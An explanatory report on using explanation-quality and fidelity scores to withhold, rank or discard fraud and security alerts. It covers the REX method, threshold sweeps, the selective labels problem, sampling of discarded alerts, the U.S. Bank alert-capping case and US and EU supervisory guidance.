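Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose a program called REX that responds to a poor explanation by withholding the prediction. It gives each explanation a quality score, φ, and compares it with a threshold, τ:

- if φ < τ, the user gets neither the prediction nor the explanation, and a person decides the case;
- otherwise, the user gets both.

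An alert filter uses the same comparison, but a low score removes the case from human review instead of sending it there. Using REX's score in a filter would therefore make a cautious rule risky.

REX calculates φ with a second classifier, which learns from explanations that already have a label of good or poor. Its inputs are the weight that the explanation gives to each feature and two measurements:

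- Faithfulness is high if the prediction changes a lot when the features with a weight are altered, and very little when the others are.
- Stability is the average correlation between explanations from ten runs on the same case.

Stradiotti and colleagues also tried adding the case itself to the inputs, but this usually made REX worse, probably because there were too few labelled explanations to learn from.

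For five public datasets, a computer program labeled an explanation as good only if it passed three tests. Its faithfulness and stability both had to be outside the lowest 10%, and it had to be plausible, meaning it agreed with more than half of a list of features that should or should not matter. For the medical data, the lists came from sources such as clinical guidelines.

The table shows some of the results. AUROC here is the chance that a good explanation gets a higher score than a poor one.

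| Task and explanation method | REX | Fidelity alone | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep or awake, SHAP | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Asleep or awake, LIME | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer surgery, LIME | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Classifier confidence was a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. On the sleep data, the classifier tended to be more confident when the explanation was poor. Fidelity alone did better in some tests than in others. With LIME on income data, it reached 0.92, close to REX's 0.98.

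The comparison favours REX because the labels partly reuse its inputs. These inputs include the faithfulness and stability measurements that decide two of the tests and the feature weights that decide the third. On a dataset of criminal records, the plausibility test listed only sex and race, as features that should not matter, so an explanation counted as plausible only if it gave both zero weight. REX reached 0.99 on this dataset with SHAP, but that rule should be easy to learn from the weights.

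In the same example, if the classifier does use race and the explanation correctly reveals this, the explanation gets a poor label and REX learns to withhold it. The developers might then never hear about the fault, as with the insurer's 50-year rule, unless the software also sends them the withheld explanation.

### The football study

Stradiotti and colleagues also tested REX on judgements by real people. They trained a classifier on 21,337 shots from four football leagues to predict the chance of a goal, then used SHAP to explain its predictions for 1,050 shots from the Italian league. The five features described things a viewer could see, such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position.

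The researchers recruited 175 people online who watched and played football. Each person rated 30 explanations, and each explanation received five ratings. The raters saw a diagram of the shot, the prediction and the explanation, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation matched the one they would have given. An average below 3 counted as poor. After the researchers removed careless raters and explanations on which people disagreed strongly, they had 718 explanations left.

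REX reached an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.46 for classifier confidence and 0.53 for an existing method that predicts how people rate explanations. The study didn't test fidelity alone, so it can't show whether REX's other inputs raised the AUROC.

This is a fairer test than the public datasets because people assigned the labels, instead of a formula that used REX's inputs. The result is also much weaker. Given one good explanation and one poor one, REX would rank them in the wrong order 36% of the time. It might do even worse on the 332 explanations the researchers removed, many of which the raters disagreed on.

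The ratings measure plausibility, since the raters could not see how the classifier had reached its prediction. The labels also did not depend on whether the player scored. REX therefore predicts whether people will find an explanation satisfactory, not whether the prediction is right. Stradiotti and colleagues say REX does not optimise accuracy and suggest combining it with methods that withhold uncertain predictions.

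If people already review every alert in a queue, handing over those with low fidelity scores changes only what the reviewer sees. Withholding the classifier score as well as the explanation could do harm. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud analysts decided much faster with the classifier score than without it, and their recall was no lower. It would be better to hide only the poor explanation.

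Handing over alerts matters more where software acts without human review. The online merchant in that experiment declined the riskiest payments automatically. A rule like REX's could send some of those payments to a person, who might spot an honest customer before the payment was refused. If the threshold withheld 5% of 1,000 automatic refusals, reviewers would get 50 extra cases. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to match the number of cases people can handle.

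### Other ways to order the queue

The classifier score is the obvious rival to fidelity. Every alert already has one, and it costs nothing extra.

The best evidence for ranking with explanations is still the Dutch bank study, in which Weerts and colleagues scored each alert by the outcomes of past cases with similar SHAP values and usually beat the classifier score. If y is 1 for a past case that was positive and 0 otherwise, and d is its distance from the new alert, the score is

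Σ (y / d) / Σ (1 / d).

Suppose the three closest cases are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and only the closest was fraud. Their weights are 10, 5 and 2, so the score is 10/17, or 0.59, compared with 0.33 for a plain average. Weighting by distance always improved the results in the simulations.

Weerts and colleagues compare cases by their SHAP values because a classifier can treat similar cases very differently. If a decision tree first splits on whether the amount is above $10,000, payments of $9,990 and $10,010 go down different branches even if they are otherwise identical. They also tried comparing the feature values directly, with and without weighting them by importance. SHAP values mostly worked best, including on the bank's fraud data.

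Reviewers may also find this kind of evidence easier to use. Four fraud analysts at the bank tried a dashboard that showed similar past cases as coloured points, and rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The test was very small and measured their opinions of the dashboard rather than their decisions.

The method needs many past verdicts, and it is coarse when true alerts are rare. At a precision of 2.6%, a random set of 20 past alerts contains no true ones about 59% of the time. Unless similar cases are much more informative than random ones, a large part of the queue will tie with a score of zero. Old verdicts can also mislead when fraudsters change their methods. If reviewers open only the alerts at the top, the team never learns that a low-ranked type has become dangerous. Ndichu and colleagues describe a simulation in which getting verdicts on the alerts most important to its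 decisions made about three times better use of analysts' verdicts.

The Microsoft system ranks incidents by urgency instead of by how likely they are to be real, because a real attack can still be minor. Its score adds up points for an incident's features, such as the detection rule, the attack technique and any critical machines involved, with more points for features that are rare across organisations. In queues from 1,000 organisations, 92.8% of the system's top ten incidents were also in the top ten chosen by experts, compared with 52.1% when it ranked by severity.

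The system's explanations list the largest terms in the sum, so they match the ranking exactly. Fidelity is therefore perfect for every incident and can't be used to rank incidents. Reviewers benefit because they never have to wonder whether an explanation is faithful.

Freitas and colleagues also point out that attackers can target a ranking, for example by avoiding the features that earn the most points. Ranking by fidelity would have a similar weakness, because an attacker who knew that poorly explained alerts were ranked last could try to behave in ways that no learned rule describes.

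Poinkar and Kazi combine the classifier's probability, the most important SHAP features, the stage of the attack and the age of the alert into an urgency score. They measure the fidelity of their explanations but leave it out of the score. This is sensible, because a ranking that relies on SHAP values needs them to be faithful, whether or not fidelity is informative about individual alerts.

### When each response makes sense

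Ranking by fidelity makes sense if a team has shown on its own reviewed alerts that fidelity improves on the classifier score. The team should use fidelity to adjust the estimated chance that an alert is true, then sort by expected payoff, so that a poor explanation can't push an alert about a potentially huge loss to the bottom. Reviewers also need enough time to reach some low-ranked alerts. Without evidence that fidelity helps, it is better to rank alerts by classifier score and possible loss.

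Discarding low-scoring alerts makes sense only if even a cautious estimate of the chance that an alert is true is below R / M. The estimate should come from alerts that weren't used to build the rules or the explanations, and it should hold for each type of attack, because an average can hide a type for which the score doesn't work. Discarding must also actually save review time.

Fidelity alone will rarely meet this standard. To bring the rig's alerts below 1%, low scores would have to be about 150 times as common among false alerts as among true ones, but among the explained alerts they were only twice as common. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' triage decisions which alerts are clearly harmless. This is a more promising basis for automatic dismissal, but a team would still have to check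 AACT's dismissals against the same standard.

Handing an alert over to a person makes sense when software would otherwise act on its own prediction, a wrong action would have serious consequences, and the person has the time and information to judge the case independently. Fidelity doesn't have to be related to whether the alert is true, because the person investigates either way. The quality score only has to find poor explanations often enough to justify the extra work. Given the results of the football study, a team should first test whether it does so on the team's own cases.

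## How a threshold set too high hides true positives

A team that discards alerts with low fidelity scores has to choose a threshold. The figures it sees in daily work tend to make a threshold that is too high look good, because they improve as the threshold rises, even when the filter is removing most of the true positives.

### A sweep over 1,000 alerts

In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 alerts, 100 are true positives, so precision without a threshold is 10%. The table shows what happens when software discards every alert below a given fidelity score.

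| Threshold | Alerts kept | True alerts kept | Precision | Recall | True alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 99 | 12% | 99% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 90 | 18% | 90% | 10 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% | 40 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% | 75 |

Recall here is the share of the 100 true alerts that the filter keeps. It leaves out any fraud that the classifier never flagged.

Raising the threshold increases precision whenever the removed alerts have a lower rate of true positives than the alerts that remain. Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 removes 150 alerts, of which 35 (23%) are true positives. That rate is more than twice the rate in the original queue but below the 30% at a threshold of 0.6, so precision still rises.

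Choosing the threshold with the highest F1, which combines precision and recall, doesn't solve the problem, because at that threshold, 0.6, the filter misses 40 of the 100 true alerts. Under the cost rule with a limit of 1%, only the lowest threshold is worth using. Of the alerts it removes, 1 in 200 (0.5%) is true, compared with 3% of the next 300 alerts that a higher threshold would remove.

An overloaded team may find more fraud after setting the threshold too high, yet still miss cases it had time to review. Suppose its reviewers have time for 200 alerts and used to open them in random order, which turned up about 20 true positives. With a threshold of 0.8, they receive only 50 alerts and find 25 true positives. Precision is five times as high, and the workload has fallen by three-quarters. But if they had reviewed 200 alerts, starting with the highest fidelity scores, they would have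 found 60.

### Why the loss stays invisible

An alert gets a verdict only when somebody reviews it. At a threshold of 0.6, the reviewers have verdicts on 200 alerts and none on the other 800. If they calculate recall from those 200 verdicts, they get 60 out of 60, or 100%.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. A lender has the same problem, since it learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias. If doctors give a definitive examination mainly to patients who tested positive, the test appears to miss very few sick people, because doctors examine few of those who tested negative.

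A bank eventually learns about some of the card fraud it missed, because cardholders dispute payments they did not make. If customers reported 4 of the 40 missed frauds, the bank would calculate its recall as 60 out of 64, or 94%, when it was actually 60%. Money laundering is harder to find this way because it often has no victim who would notice and complain.

Statistical methods can sometimes estimate missing verdicts from similar cases that have one. A strict threshold makes this difficult because no alert with a fidelity below 0.6 has a verdict. The team would have to assume that whatever holds above the threshold also holds below it, which is what it needs to check.

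The missing verdicts also affect later versions of the classifier. If developers leave the discarded alerts out of the training data, the next classifier learns nothing from the 40 missed frauds. If the software records every discarded alert as false, the next classifier is trained to treat those frauds as legitimate. It will probably give similar payments lower scores, and some will no longer raise an alert. Someone would then have to check payments that the classifier had never flagged, because these payments would not appear among the discarded alerts.

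A threshold set too high is most likely to hide new kinds of fraud. As with the attack through the factory rig's camera, no learned rule fits a new scheme well, so the scheme's alerts get low fidelity scores. The filter discards them, so the program that learns the rules still has no examples of the scheme the next time it runs. Someone who learns how a fixed rule works may also be able to exploit it.

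### Choosing the threshold for a required recall

To avoid relying on precision, a team can decide how many true alerts it is willing to lose and work backwards to a threshold.

1. Collect alerts that reviewers judged regardless of their fidelity scores, and that nobody used to build the classifier or the explanation method.
2. Decide on the required recall before looking at the results.
3. Sort the true alerts by fidelity and choose the highest threshold that keeps the required share.

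With 100 true alerts and a required recall of 95%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest fidelity score among them, assuming no ties. Reviewers would not see the five true alerts that score below it.

Because recall will vary on new alerts, a team that loses 5 of 100 true alerts can be 95% confident only that recall on future alerts of the same kind will be at least about 90%. To raise that figure to 95%, the team would have to lower the threshold to the second-lowest score among the 100 true alerts, which loses one of them. With fewer than 59 true alerts, even a threshold that loses none of them can't support a recall of 95%. In the card payment example, where precision was 2.6%, collecting 59 true alerts would take about 2,300 reviews.

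Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for REX either by the number of cases people can handle or by withholding the same share of cases as the share of poor explanations in the training data. Neither method accounts for how many true alerts fall below the threshold. Both are reasonable when a person decides the withheld cases, but unsuitable for a filter that discards alerts. If half of the explanations in the invented queue were poor, matching that share would set the threshold at 0.4 and lose 10 true alerts. If 80% were poor, it would lose 40.

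### Checking recall by type of alert

Overall recall can be acceptable even when the filter removes almost all the true alerts for one type of fraud. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the 100 true alerts in the invented queue cover three types of fraud.

| Type of fraud | True alerts | Kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card details | 70 | 69 | 99% |
| Account takeover | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| New gift card scheme | 8 | 1 | 13% |
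| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

A team that required 90% recall would accept this threshold, even though it hides seven of the eight frauds in the new scheme. Himmelhuber and colleagues reported similarly uneven losses on the factory rig.

A perfect result is weak evidence when a type has so few cases. If the threshold keeps all eight of a type's true alerts, the real recall for that type could still be as low as 69%. For credential use on the rig, where it kept three out of three, the real recall could be as low as 37%. Until a type has enough reviewed cases, the safest policy is to rank its alerts without discarding any.

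Such an exemption works only if the software can identify an alert's type before anyone reviews it. Reviewers may recognise a gift card scheme only after an investigation, so the team may have to group alerts by something simpler, such as the detection rule or the payment channel. This check also can't cover schemes that began after the team collected its data. To find those, the team has to look at alerts the filter is discarding now.

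### Reviewing a random sample of discarded alerts

The most direct check is to take discarded alerts at random and have someone review them. If the share of true alerts among the discards is p, the chance that n random reviews find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

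| Reviews, none true | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% |

Three hundred clean reviews support a rate below 1% and take five hours at a minute each. The limit of about 10% for the 27 unexplained alerts on the factory rig comes from the first row and assumes that those alerts were independent.

One true alert in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/n. A team that finds one in 300 reviews can only say that the rate is below 1.6%, and it would need about 475 reviews in total, with no further true alerts, to get the bound back under 1%.

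A low rate of true alerts among the discards does not guarantee high recall when the filter discards many alerts. In the card payment example, about 2,000 alerts had low fidelity, and there were 135 true alerts in all. A rate of 1% among the 2,000 would mean 20 missed frauds, or 15% of the true alerts. By the same formula, showing that the loss is no more than 5% would take about 900 reviews that find no fraud, or somewhat fewer because the sample would be such a large part of the discards, and the filter would then no longer save much work.

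When the sample does contain true alerts, the team can use it to estimate recall. Suppose reviewers check 80 of the 800 alerts discarded at a threshold of 0.6 and find four true ones. Each sampled alert represents ten discarded alerts, so the estimate is 40 missed frauds and a recall of 60 out of 100. This corrects the verification bias, but with only four cases the estimate is imprecise. The number missed could plausibly be from 11 to 98, which puts recall between 38% and 85%. The team would still know that its apparent recall of 100% was wrong.

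These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every true alert they open. If they miss about half, as the online merchant's fraud analysts did, 300 clean reviews support a rate below 2%, not 1%. Reviewers may also be less careful with an alert they know the software rejected, so it is better to mix the sample into the ordinary queue unmarked.

A sample of alerts just below the threshold helps a team decide whether to lower it a little. In the invented queue, 30 of the 300 alerts between 0.4 and 0.6 are true, which is a good reason to move the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. But that 10% rate would overstate the loss among all 800 discards, of which 5% are true. Such a sample can also understate the loss, because alerts from a new scheme that no rule describes may have fidelity scores near zero and would then be left out. A team that can take only one sample should draw it from all the discards.

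### Waiting alerts and changed settings

If the team ranks alerts without discarding them, it can raise each alert's priority the longer the alert waits, so that a low fidelity score delays review but doesn't prevent it. After two weeks, for example, an alert that started with an expected payoff of 250 and gained 50 points per day would rank equally with a new alert worth 950.

A bonus for waiting works only if reviewers can roughly keep up. If 200 alerts arrive each day and reviewers have time for 150, 50 go unread in any order, and too large a bonus would delay urgent new alerts. The team could instead reserve a fixed number of daily reviews for alerts chosen at random from the bottom of the queue. Fifteen a day would provide 300 random reviews in 20 working days, which is enough for the 1% bound if all of them are clean.

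These checks apply to one combination of classifier and explanation method. Fidelity depends on settings such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood, so changing them can make the filter discard an alert it would have kept before, even though the event and the classifier are the same. Before changing settings, a team should run the old and new versions on the same labelled alerts and choose the threshold again.

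The share of alerts the filter discards each week is a useful early warning because it requires no verdicts. If it jumps from 50% to 70% after a software update, something is wrong with the threshold or the scores. A steady share is less informative, since the mix of discarded alerts could still have changed.

### How one bank tested below its thresholds

Banks have faced this problem for years in transaction monitoring, where software searches payments for signs of money laundering. An investigator reviews each alert, and the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities if the suspicion still looks justified. The software's thresholds usually apply to payment amounts or patterns rather than fidelity, but setting them too high hides cases in the same way.

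The best documented example is a failure at U.S. Bank, a large American bank that limited the number of alerts its software produced. FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that enforces the country's main anti-money-laundering law, the Bank Secrecy Act, describes the case in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The bank ran 22 queries on its transactions and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most.

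From 2007 to April 2012, the bank also ran what it called below-threshold testing. Staff took a sample of cases that had fallen just short of the alert limits, and investigators reviewed them as if they were ordinary alerts. If many turned out to be suspicious, the limits were too strict. In November 2011, the staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed over the past year had led to a report.

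This means that the bank's own investigators would have reported about half of these cases if the software had shown them. A report records a suspicion, so the reported transactions were not necessarily money laundering. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead. According to FinCEN, it did so because the results showed a continuing problem.

The limits were based more on staffing than on risk. In 2012, the bank had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. One employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts the team worked on depended increasingly on staffing levels alone, and called this a risk. A team makes the same kind of decision when it bases a fidelity threshold on how many alerts its reviewers can handle.

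Another rule stopped a query from generating a new alert on any account that had produced an alert in the previous 90 days, even if the earlier one had led to a report. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that the bank classed as productive.

The bank later reviewed the suppressed alerts from part of the period, mainly six-month blocks in 2013 and 2014. It found that suppressing them had kept it from reporting more than $318 million in suspicious activity, and it filed 1,528 late reports. These figures are known only because of that review, and they are incomplete because it did not cover all the years in which the limits applied.

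FinCEN also criticised how the bank checked its monitoring software. The employee who managed the software prepared the validation reports, although a supervisor had recommended an independent review. The same conflict of interest can arise with a fidelity filter if the person who chose the threshold also selects and judges the sample. FinCEN later penalised a bank official personally, and said subordinates and regulators had warned him that capping alerts was dangerous.

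### What supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies in April 2026, replaces the general 2011 guidance on statistical models and a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own versions at the same time. The OCC's bulletin (2026) also rescinds its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

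The new guidance is not binding and is mainly intended for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple fixed rules. It would therefore cover a classifier, and probably a fidelity score calculated from a fitted surrogate, but probably not a rule that flags every cash deposit above a certain amount.

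The guidance recommends outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's outputs with what actually happened. For alerts that a fidelity filter discards, nobody knows what happened unless someone reviews a sample. The guidance leaves the size and frequency of any sample to the bank. It also says that using a model beyond its original purpose adds uncertainty, and recommends considering further analysis of the new use. A fidelity score designed to assess explanations has a new purpose once it decides which alerts people see.

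The rules that FinCEN applied to U.S. Bank require banks' anti-money-laundering programmes to include internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed changes that would put more weight on measurable effectiveness and on directing resources to the greatest risks. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), the proposal would leave the essential structure of these programmes intact. More emphasis on effectiveness could strengthen the case for sampling discarded alerts, because a programme with high precision can still miss suspicious activity.

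US bank examiners also take their own samples. The FFIEC, the council that sets their common standards, instructs them in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* to choose accounts partly according to weaknesses in the bank's monitoring system. A bank that never reviews activity below its alert threshold may therefore learn about missed cases from its examiner.

New York has more specific requirements for monitoring software. *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021) lists testing before and after a system goes into use, including tests of the detection logic, input data and output. Institutions must also document their detection scenarios and the assumptions and thresholds behind them. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) similarly says that institutions should test their monitoring programmes before and after launch, and aim to review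 them at least once a year.

The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published draft guidelines on monitoring in June 2026, covering both financial and non-financial businesses (AMLA, 2026). *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that under the draft, firms should assess alerts without undue delay and prioritise them by risk. They should also test their monitoring regularly, using evidence such as past reports and new threats. If they materially change their monitoring logic or methods, they should follow a documented transition process and validate the result. Replacing the explanation method behind a filter could well count as a material change.

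Under the draft, firms should close cases automatically only when automated analysis shows no sign of suspicious activity or another material risk. A low fidelity score alone would hardly meet this condition, because it concerns the explanation, not whether the payment is suspicious. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026. A firm that plans to close alerts automatically should work from the final wording, since the June draft was only a proposal.
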